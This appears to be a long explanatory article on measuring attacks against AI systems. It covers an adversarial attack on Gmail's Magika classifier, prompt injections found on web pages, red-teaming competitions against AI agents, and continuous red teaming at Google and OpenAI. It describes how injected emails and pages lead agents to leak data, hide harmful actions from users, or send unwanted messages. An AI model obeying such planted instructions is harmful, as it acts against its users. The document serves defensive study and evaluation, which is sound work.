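Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues tested Gmail's malware detector with Google's permission and found that calculating an attack was easier than disguising the malware by hand (*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, 2025). Most of the team worked at Google or Google DeepMind. Nasr had also led the study that broke twelve language-model defences.

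Gmail first compares an attachment with known malware. If it finds no match, classifiers, including a neural network called Magika, identify the file's type and send it to a scanner specialised for that type. An attacker who fools Magika can get a malicious PDF sent to the scanner for Windows programs, which isn't designed to recognise it. Fooling Magika is much easier than fooling the PDF scanner.

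Google had adopted Magika because it outperformed the earlier rules in tests that measured only ordinary performance. Its F1 score for identifying file types was 12% higher, and it let 11% more files reach specialised scanners for malicious documents. Its developers had stated that they did not design it to withstand attacks, but Gmail came to depend on it for some types of file.

Changing 13 bytes of a malware file was enough to make Magika, Google's file-type classifier, misidentify it in 90% of cases. The version studied reads at most 1,536 bytes of each file, and 13 bytes is less than 1% of that. The team had white-box access because Google had published Magika with the same parameters it used in Gmail. Against a repaired version, a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has since deployed the repaired version.

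The repair clearly helped, but the two results can't be compared directly because the original attacker could see everything, whereas the new defence relies on keeping some information about the model secret. Nasr and colleagues also point out that a criminal isn't limited to changing 50 bytes. Nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious file, so the attacker can change as many as they like as long as the file still does its harm. The number of changed bytes is therefore useful for comparing defences, but not for estimating how often malware will get through.

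Most of the tests also measured only whether the attack fooled Magika, but the researchers showed as a proof of concept that some files could evade the entire pipeline.

This was an adaptive attack on a production system, but the attackers were researchers who sent malware only to themselves. Nasr and colleagues agree that there are very few known cases of real attackers using gradients to cause harm. The attack weakens the cost argument for production systems whose models are also published. Attackers can practise on the published model for free and in private, which removes much of the expense that Apruzzese and colleagues describe. Publishing the model also lets outsiders find the weakness and report it.

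### Prompt injection on the public web

Attackers now have a very easy way to target AI agents that browse the web, since anyone who can write a web page can put instructions on it. To find out how often people do this, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The search covered blogs, forums, comment sections and other static pages, but not social media.

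The researchers looked for known injection patterns. Most matches came from research papers, blog posts and articles about prompt injection, so they used Google's Gemini model and human reviewers to remove these. SecurityWeek reports that the remaining injections included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, attempts to influence search results, harmless guidance for agents and some malicious attacks.

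Malicious prompt injections on web pages rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to a Google passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. The percentage alone doesn't show how common they are, because an increase from 50 pages to 66 would also be 32%. Some pages told the agent to delete all the files on its user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work. Most of the people who wrote the injections seemed to be experimenting or joking, and they hadn't copied the advanced methods in recent research.

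These pages show that people are attacking browsing agents, but not that they have adapted their attacks to any particular agent. Google's count comes from a search for known patterns, which would probably miss a carefully adapted injection. Such a search works like a filter that recognises known injections, and the adaptive attacks that succeeded against such filters often contained nothing obviously harmful. The count also doesn't show how many agents read these pages or followed their instructions.

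A case from December 2025 had a clearer commercial purpose. According to a second-hand account, AI Productivity's *Palo Alto Networks Finds Prompt Injection Attacks Actively Weaponized Across the Web*, the security company's research team, Unit 42, found a website that used 24 injection techniques at once to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. Although the site's owner was targeting a particular kind of defence, this looks more like a static attack by someone who didn't know which techniques would succeed than an adaptive one. Someone who had learned from the reviewer's decisions would probably have kept the techniques that worked and dropped the rest.

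### Whether such attacks are rare or missed

The small number of confirmed cases could mean that attacks are rare or that most of them go unnoticed or unreported. Suppose attackers succeed $N$ times, victims notice a share $d$ of these successes, and they publish a share $r$ of what they notice. The expected number of public cases is then

$$K = N\,d\,r$$

If victims noticed 10% of successful evasions and published 5% of those, 1,000 successful evasions would produce five public cases. These percentages are invented, but they show why a short list of incidents can't settle the question without some idea of $d$ and $r$.

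Both figures are probably underestimates. A system that has been fooled raises no alarm, so someone has to discover the attack another way, perhaps through a victim's complaint. Investigators may also not know what to look for. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which only 5 of 28 organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and a 2022 survey in which 28.7% of practitioners reported knowing about it. Companies that notice attacks have commercial reasons not to disclose them. The firm that supplied Draganovic and colleagues with phishing pages required a confidentiality agreement and appears in their paper under a false name.

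Security vendors publish more, but they have products to sell. Palo Alto Networks benefits if customers worry about prompt injection, and so does Forcepoint, another security company, which reported injections on the web in the same week as Google. But a company whose detector is easy to fool by calculation has a reason to call such attacks unimportant. Forecasts have also been unreliable. In 2020, the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve adversarial examples, poisoned training data or stolen models, but Apruzzese and colleagues found no evidence of a share close to that.

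*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese and co-authors for this and adds no new search, so it doesn't show that the claim still held in 2026.

The phishing logs are better evidence that calculated attacks were rare, because they don't depend on a victim's decision to publish. An attacker who couldn't see the detector's scores would have had to design pages to fool another model and hope they also fooled the detector. Some of these pages would probably have fooled it only partly, leaving it uncertain. Two researchers looked at 4,600 of the uncertain pages and saw no clear example, so it is unlikely that many phishers were using such methods in July 2022.

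Attacks that query a system repeatedly should also leave traces. Eykholt and colleagues attacked an image classifier protected by a monitor that looks for suspiciously similar queries. On a model with adversarial training, the monitor caught 93 of 100 white-box attacks and 87 of 100 black-box ones. But attackers succeeded almost every time when they sent enough ordinary queries between their attack queries to exceed the monitor's memory. An attacker who practises on a private copy, as was possible with Magika, sends no suspicious queries. The lack of traces is therefore evidence that ordinary criminals have not made such attacks, but much weaker evidence that well-funded groups have not.

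Attackers probably often adapt in simpler ways that don't need gradients, such as testing revised malware against public scanners or looking for new jailbreaks as chatbots improve. Most likely, mathematically calculated attacks were rare, at least until 2022, while trial and error against deployed systems was routine and mostly unrecorded.

Companies could narrow the uncertainty by checking a random sample of the inputs their detectors confidently accept. If analysts examined 3,000 such pages and found no phishing, the $3/N$ bound would put the share of missed phishing pages below one in 1,000. A detector that confidently accepts 300,000 pages a month could still miss up to 300 phishing pages in that time.

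## Public attack competitions

Companies rarely publish how often attackers try to fool their systems and fail. Public competitions provide such figures because the organisers log every attempt. They build simulated versions of deployed agents, such as a shopping assistant or a coding agent, and pay outsiders to make them misbehave. Participants bring a wide range of ideas, and their attacks are adaptive because they see each response immediately and can adjust their next attempt. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues held to test particular defences, participants collectively succeeded in scenarios where an automated search had failed.

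*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a blog post from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, argues that competitions are particularly useful for testing models that already resist known attacks. A fixed test no longer reveals many flaws in such a model.

### The Agent Red Teaming Challenge of 2025

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a platform owned by Gray Swan, a security company. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking agents built on 22 language models. Each of the 44 scenarios had a policy for the agent to follow and a violation for participants to cause, such as disclosing another patient's medical records. Participants could talk to the agent directly or hide instructions in material it read. Automated judges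 decided whether an attack had worked, and human experts handled appeals.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. They found successful attacks on every model for every target behaviour. The paper reports higher success rates because it divides by user sessions instead of attempts: 12.7% overall, 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for hidden instructions.

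Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attack per scenario, the models violated their policies in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, the rate was close to 100% for most models. These rates are so high because every replayed attack had already worked on some model, so they apply only to an attacker who starts with a good collection of attacks.

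Attacks that worked on the most resistant models usually worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to have the same weaknesses.

### The indirect prompt injection competition

A second Gray Swan competition covered only attacks that hid instructions in outside material. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The prizes totalled $40,000.

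In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. For example, an email assistant might mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user would then have no reason to check what the agent had done.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate per attempt, 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 8.5%. Participants found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. (The final results leave out four scenarios from a trial round.)

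The secrecy requirement accounts for part of this seventeenfold difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also met the other conditions, for a success rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, the published figures imply a harmful action in about 2% of attempts, and about a quarter of those met the other conditions, for a success rate of 0.5%. For an attacker who doesn't mind being discovered afterwards, the difference between the two models is therefore about eightfold.

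Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks found on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker can therefore develop attacks on one model and use them against another, as with the web agents and driving models, but attacks developed on an easy model are unlikely to work on a hard one.

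### Whether more capable models resist better

Both research teams compared attack success with scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, which gives some evidence on whether ordinary test scores indicate how secure a model is. In 2025, attacks succeeded somewhat less often against more capable models, but there were many exceptions. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but its resistance to attacks did not improve proportionally. The models o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but differed substantially in how well they resisted attacks.

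A model's GPQA score is a poor substitute for testing the model with attacks. In 2026, the correlation between GPQA score and attack success across 13 models was −0.31, which would account for only about a tenth of the variation between them and could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Within the Claude family, the larger models did resist better. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's developer and training matter more than its general capability.

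### From one attempt to many

In the 2026 competition, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded, a rate of 3.2%. A persistent attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is much higher. If each attempt independently had a 3.2% chance of success, the earlier formula for $t$ tries, $1-(1-q)^t$, would give a 28% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 96% chance in 100. With each model's own success rate, the same formula gives 5% and 39% for Opus 4.5, and 59% and nearly 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

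The assumption that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed is wrong, however, because some scenarios are much harder than others. An attacker who has failed 50 times has probably met a hard scenario and will probably fail again. Suppose that half of all scenarios were impossible to attack and the other half had a success rate of 6.4% per attempt. The average would still be 3.2%, but 100 attempts per scenario would produce at least one success in only about 50% of scenarios, not 96%.

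Measured rates show the same effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for one, ten and 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark with stronger attacks. Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures from a later benchmark, including some for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | At least one success, if independent | At least one success, measured |
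|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The formula's estimate is reasonably accurate for ten attempts on Opus 4.5 but far too high for 100. The formula also overestimates how many scenarios participants beat in the competition. They made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of roughly 320 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would be expected to succeed at least once in about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they did so in 13. Participants didn't divide their attempts evenly among the scenarios, which may explain part of the shortfall.

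Attackers also learn, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. Successes against several models accumulated faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found a method others could reuse. But over the whole competition, the attack success rate for each model stayed roughly constant.

Once an attacker has found an attack that works, the average success rate no longer applies. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. This resembles Goodfellow's attacker, who searches for one mistake and then repeats it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises one of them. The attacker may fail hundreds of times first, but can do so in private, and most victims would receive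 only the version that works.

### Newer models and old attacks

Gray Swan repeated the competition in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Gray Swan has turned attacks from these rounds into a benchmark for newer models. The table shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Its figures come from the July figures that Schneier quotes and from Anthropic's report of 1 September.

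| Model | July benchmark | September benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | not reported | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not reported | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | not reported |
| Best model from another developer | 16.5% (Muse Spark) | 9.2% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |

Newer Claude models clearly did better than their predecessors, while GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly better than GPT-5.5. Two smaller versions of GPT-5.6 did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%. Google's models also improved. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the 2,679 attacks from the first competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Participants had developed 344 of these attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which biases the comparison against it. But even if all 344 worked again, its rate on the remaining attacks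 would be about 37%, still more than twice the newer model's.

Old attacks therefore succeed much less often against some models. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, Anthropic stopped using the benchmark from the 2025 challenge because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes a technique that imitates the model's reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, the technique succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

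Progress has been uneven, however. Reflection tested recent open models with a fixed attack that comes with AgentDojo, the agent benchmark used in many earlier experiments. The attack failed in all 949 attempts against Kimi K3 but succeeded in 43.4% of attempts against Inkling 1T.

Scores can also get worse when the model stays the same. Opus 5's attack success rate rose from 2.0% to 4.8% between July and September, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The new attacks may have been better, or the new scenarios harder to defend. The test procedure had also changed, with some requests now going to an older model when a safety filter intervened.

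The benchmark probably understates what attackers could do to the newest models. Anthropic says that models score worse if participants attacked them in the competitions, because people tailor attacks to their targets. It therefore reports results only for models that were not in the competitions. This makes the comparison fairer, but it means the results come from transfer attacks, which were developed against other models.

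In a separate test, Gray Swan trained an attack program on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Opus 5, it succeeded in 91% of attempts and at least once in every scenario. An additional safeguard reduced the success rate per attempt to 18%, but the program still succeeded at least once in every scenario. Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically well equipped because it trained on the scenarios used in the test. Even so, a low success rate for replayed competition attacks doesn't rule out a high one for adaptive attacks.

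### Who attacked what, and why

Participants in the 2026 competition could switch between models and scenarios at any time. To stop them from targeting a particular company, the organisers replaced the models' names with aliases that differed for each participant. Most models had 130 to 160 attackers, and attacks did not clearly succeed more often against models with more attackers.

The number of attackers is a poor measure of their skill, though. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of attempts and successes, so the results depend heavily on how a few dozen people spent their time. One participant submitted a set of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If that person hadn't entered, several models might have looked safer without being any harder to attack.

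Prizes also affect where people direct their effort. Prizes in 2025 rewarded the number of successes, speed, and being the first to succeed against a particular model in a particular scenario. Gray Swan paid 161 people and offered the top ten fast-tracked job interviews. A prize for many successes encourages people to reuse a working trick on easy targets, which raises the success rate on those targets. People competing for a first success are drawn to combinations of model and scenario that nobody has beaten, where most attempts fail. Criminals have other incentives, and anyone with an attack worth more than the prize has a reason to keep it secret.

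A low success rate can therefore mean that a model is hard to attack or that few skilled people tried. Willison (2026), a software developer, made this point about a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts had failed. He said those failures did not guarantee that the model would withstand someone with a more sophisticated approach. If the attempts had been independent draws from a fixed population of attacks, the $3/N$ bound would put that population's success rate below one in 2,000, but the bound would not apply to a better attacker who hadn't taken part.

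The simulations are easier to attack than real deployments in some ways and harder in others. In the 2026 competition, participants saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers asked companies to turn off their filters. Real attackers would usually know less and face more defences, but they might have several chances to influence the same agent as it works. The competition allowed only one injection in one turn.

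Dziemian and colleagues go too far in calling their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. Each rate averages skilled attempts with unskilled ones, and a skilled attacker can do better than the average. Reflection's report describes a newer three-week public challenge in which participants attack production agent software, which should at least make the targets more realistic.

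## Continuous red teaming in practice

A competition tests particular models for a few weeks, but attackers can keep working on a deployed system as long as it stays in use. Several large developers therefore attack their own systems continually, fix the weaknesses they find, and attack the fixed versions.

### The cycle step by step

The cycle starts with a threat model, because testers can't recognise a successful attack until they have decided what the attacker wants and can do. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe one that Google DeepMind uses for its Gemini models. A user asks Gemini to summarise some emails, and one of the emails comes from an attacker who wants Gemini to forward the user's private information. The attacker controls the text $a$ of that email. They may be able to guess the user's request $u$,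 but they don't know the private information $d$. They therefore look for a text that works on as many users as possible:

$$\max_a\;\Pr_{u,d}\big[M(u,d,a)\text{ sends }d\text{ to the attacker}\big]$$

Here $M$ is the model. The attacker can practise on invented users with invented secrets. Shi and colleagues focus on reusable texts like this because an attacker can create one with few resources and send it to many people.

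*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists four sources of attacks that Google uses: teams of people who simulate attackers, programs that generate and refine attacks, outside researchers who earn rewards for reporting attacks, and attacks that have become public. Shi and colleagues tested three such programs against a version of Gemini 2.0 without defences. In each scenario, at least one of them found a text that worked on over 70% of test cases. Creating a highly successful text cost less than $10.

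Next, someone has to confirm the findings and group them. Google's staff reproduce each attack, check whether they already know about it, classify it by technique and effect, and assign it to an owner. An attack that nobody can reproduce may be a grading error, and 50 reports with one cause may need only one fix.

Before making the repair, Google generates variants of the attack, so that the repair doesn't just block the original wording. It uses some variants for training and holds others back for testing. The repair may change the model, a filter or the agent's permissions.

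The retest needs both old and new attacks. Old attacks show whether the repair works and whether it has undone an earlier one, as ordinary updates did to hardened malware detectors. New attacks show whether an attacker can get around the repair. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences against three kinds of attack. In 16 of the 24 comparisons, attacks fitted to the defence did at least as well as attacks made without it. In the other eight, the unfitted attacks did better, possibly because the defence confused the search for attacks without removing the weakness. Testers who ran only new attacks would have overrated the defence in those eight cases.

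After release, the developer watches for attacks on the product, because outsiders will try things that its own testers did not. Fortune (2025) reported that users were posting examples of successful prompt injections soon after OpenAI launched its browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. The developer adds such attacks to its tests and starts the cycle again. It also needs a new threat model whenever the product gains a new tool or a new source of data.

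A single test before release misses attacks that people invent and features that the developer adds after it. Any repairs the test prompts also go untested unless someone attacks the system again.

### Why a retest needs new attacks

A US government exercise from January 2025 shows how much a retest can miss if it uses only known attacks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes AgentDojo tests of agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the time, this model was among the best at resisting injected instructions, and it resisted known attacks much better than the previous version.

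CAISI staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace and scored them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's banking, travel and messaging environments, which they were not designed for.

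CAISI also found that repeating attacks raised the average success rate on five malicious tasks from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. As in the competitions, repetition helped less than if the attempts had been independent, probably because the agent nearly always resisted some of the attacks.

The average also doesn't show how much harm each attack does. One of the five tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to download and run a malicious program. The download task had a high success rate and could give an attacker control of the user's computer. CAISI therefore recommends reporting the results for each task separately.

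Google DeepMind got a similar result when it retrained Gemini. Shi and colleagues used their search programs to produce many thousands of successful injections, paired each one with a response that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked, and trained Gemini 2.5 on the pairs. They then tested it on 1,799 prompts with injections made for Gemini 2.0. The attack success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5.

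New searches against Gemini 2.5 gave much less favourable results. The table shows how often the best text from each search made the model leak a passport number. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
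| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Retraining lowered the attacks' average success rate by 47 percentage points, and some of the protection carried over to the calendar tool. But the biggest improvement was against Beam Search, which adds strings of random-looking characters. TAP, which has a language model rewrite the injection in ordinary language, still succeeded almost every time in the calendar scenario. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped after the first test.

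Shi and colleagues ran these tests on the model alone, without the other safeguards in Google's products. When they added a safeguard they had tried earlier, a warning after the outside text not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had held TAP to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection in this scenario came from the warning, not the retraining. A real product couldn't easily use the warning, because users sometimes want an assistant to share their details with someone they trust. The researchers also suspect that the warning is particularly suited to their simple test, in which the attacker needs only one extra action.

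### OpenAI's automated attackers

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to attack Atlas with prompt injections. The attacker can send a draft injection to a simulator, which predicts what the browser agent would do and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. It can then revise the draft and try again before choosing a final version. OpenAI hides the agent's reasoning from outsiders, so its own attacker has an advantage over them.

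In one example, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI reports that its attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI responded by retraining the agent, giving the new version to all Atlas users, and strengthening the safeguards around it.

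That announcement contains no attack success rates from before or after the repair, and no count of the attacks found. It is reasonable evidence that the automated attacker found things people had missed, but it doesn't show how much harder Atlas became to attack. According to Gavish, Google runs simulated attacks on applications such as Gmail and Docs with and without each new defence. This is a good way to isolate the defence's effect, but he doesn't publish the results. The one figure he gives, a 75% increase in synthetic data generation, measures the red team's output, not the product's security.

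OpenAI has published more about GPT-Red, the attacker model it announced in July 2026. *GPT-Red* reports that in a copy of the indirect prompt injection competition, the model successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. This reverses the result of the earlier contest, in which people collectively did better than an automated search. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts on each side, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

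GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that managed a working vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulated copy and then used its attacks on the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. The attacks worked on a live system, though real attackers may not have a close copy of their target to practise on.

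OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Its failure rate was 3.77% when the attacker's instructions were hidden in outside content, as TechRepublic reported. The second rate is the relevant one for an agent that reads strangers' emails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives that rate as 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, about one-eighteenth of Sol's.

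This is a large improvement, and a rate of one failure in about 500 attempts would give many attackers trouble. But the improvement was measured against GPT-Red, and OpenAI used the same approach to train the model. Such training doesn't always stop even a familiar attacker. TAP helped produce Gemini 2.5's training data and still often succeeded against Gemini 2.5. An unfamiliar attacker might do better. OpenAI's jailbreak tests guard against this problem more carefully. Half of the prompts in each fixed test come from an attacker that supplied no training data. Another test uses unfamiliar attackers that can adjust over several turns, and counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed.

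The system card also drops two older injection tests because recent models scored nearly perfectly on them. A developer that runs the cycle for long enough has to replace its tests, or they stop showing differences between versions.

Outside testers are another check on a company's own red teaming. In an account of its work with the US and UK institutes, OpenAI says the UK AI Security Institute sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its policies, and some to train its classifiers further.

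### Thousands of attacks with the same idea

Red teams often report how many successful attacks they have found, but this number can be misleading if most of the attacks are versions of one idea. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection of attacks makes better training data.

The researchers started with two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which use reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. They ran each program against a small open model on 560 practice tasks and kept every injection that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

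The researchers then trained separate copies of the model on each collection and tested them with one fixed attack and two adaptive ones that the training had not included. They repeated the experiment with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with two training methods. One method, reinforcement learning, rewarded the agent for completing the user's task without obeying the injection, and the other trained it to imitate recorded good behaviour. The table shows the success rate of the strongest of the three attacks on 40 test cases. The last column is for an attack program that He and colleagues designed themselves.

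| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

In three of the four settings, the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. This compares two trained agents, so it doesn't show that training made either one easier to hijack.

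The evidence that the larger collection did harm is weak. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the first row differs by eight cases, 19 against 11. The other rows differ by only one or two cases, which could easily be chance. Zorz also notes that the researchers chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates are higher than they would be on typical tasks. A safer conclusion is that collecting more successful attacks doesn't reliably produce a more robust agent.

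He and colleagues think the attack programs got stuck repeating tricks that worked. Once a program finds one, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn its reward by using it on every task. Both programs had features meant to encourage variety, but these measured variety in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it met the variety requirement by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

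### How to measure variety

PIPETTE measures variety in the attacks' strategies instead. A language model reads each successful injection and describes how it diverts the agent, leaving out details of the task such as names and account numbers. The researchers convert each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and put these lists side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$. They then look for a small set of basic strategies, the columns of $D$, that can reproduce all of the descriptions:

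$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\;\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_{1,1}$$

The matrix $\Gamma$ records how much of each basic strategy goes into each description. The first term is the error in reproducing the descriptions. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\alpha$, that favors using only a few strategies per description. A description can still combine more than one strategy, which allows for injections that combine two tricks.

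For a new injection, the method finds the most relevant strategies in $D$, and another language model grades how fully they explain the injection. He and colleagues rescale the grade to run from 0 to 1 and call it the explainability score, $\mathrm{ES}$. A reworded version of a known attack should score near 1, and an attack with a new idea should score near 0. PIPETTE's attack program gets an additional reward of

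$$r=s\,(1-\mathrm{ES})$$

where $s$ is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. A program can't earn this reward with an original attack that fails, or with a successful attack that only repeats an old idea. The researchers also rebuild the set of strategies regularly, so that a trick stops earning the reward once the program has used it.

The same score shows how much a collection covers. If the strategies in it explain attacks from another source well, it probably contains the ideas behind them. RL-Hammer's collection for Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.20 on one set of unseen attacks, and PISmith's stopped improving early, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. This fits the researchers' explanation, but they calculated the score on only one family of unseen attacks, and it relies on language models' judgement.

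Training on PIPETTE's attacks gave the best result in every row of the table. PIPETTE also produced the largest collection, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, so a large collection isn't harmful in itself. He and colleagues acknowledge that the programs differed in the number of attacks and how they sampled them, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

Teams without such a system can still use simpler measures once they have sorted their findings by strategy. Let $p_k$ be the share of successful attacks that use strategy $k$. The effective number of strategies, a measure that ecologists use for species, is

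$$\frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

Suppose a team has 7,000 successful attacks. One strategy accounts for 90% of them, and ten others account for 1% each. The team has found 11 strategies, but the effective number is only about 1.2.

A red team can use the Good–Turing estimate to quickly judge how likely a search is to find new attack strategies. If $n$ successful attacks include $f_1$ strategies that appeared exactly once, the chance that the next success uses a new strategy is roughly $f_1/n$. With 1,000 successes and 20 strategies seen once, it is about 2%. The estimate assumes that the search keeps sampling in the same way, so it can show when one attack program has few new strategies left to find, but not how many a different attacker would find.

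### Other safeguards and their costs

Red teaming can prove that a system has weaknesses but can't prove that none remain. It also takes a lot of time or computing power. OpenAI says human red teaming is too slow to supply the quantity and variety of attacks that training needs. It trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, which few other organisations could afford.

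Developers therefore also use safeguards that don't depend on finding each attack in advance. A simple model helps to compare them. Suppose an attacker makes $n$ attempts a day, each succeeds with probability $q$ and does harm $h$, and the developer takes $T$ days to notice and repair the weakness. The expected harm is

$$H=n\,q\,h\,T$$

Limits on what the system may do mainly reduce $h$. An agent that isn't logged in to the user's bank can't send money from it, however good the injection is. OpenAI advises Atlas users to stay logged out where possible, to check the agent's requests for confirmation, and to give it specific tasks instead of telling it to do whatever their emails require. In December 2025, according to Tech Digest, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection may never be fully preventable and told organisations to concentrate on reducing its impact.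 Such limits make the system somewhat less useful, as with Progent and CaMeL, and confirmation works only if users read what they approve.

Rate limits reduce $n$, and they slow an attacker who has to practise on the live system. TAP needed 2,160 queries to find its best calendar attack on Gemini 2.5. With a limit of 100 queries a day, that would take one account about 22 days, but 22 accounts could do it in one day. Rate limits are also less useful against indirect injection than against jailbreaks, because the attacker can practise on another model or a private copy, and the final attack reaches the agent through its users' ordinary requests.

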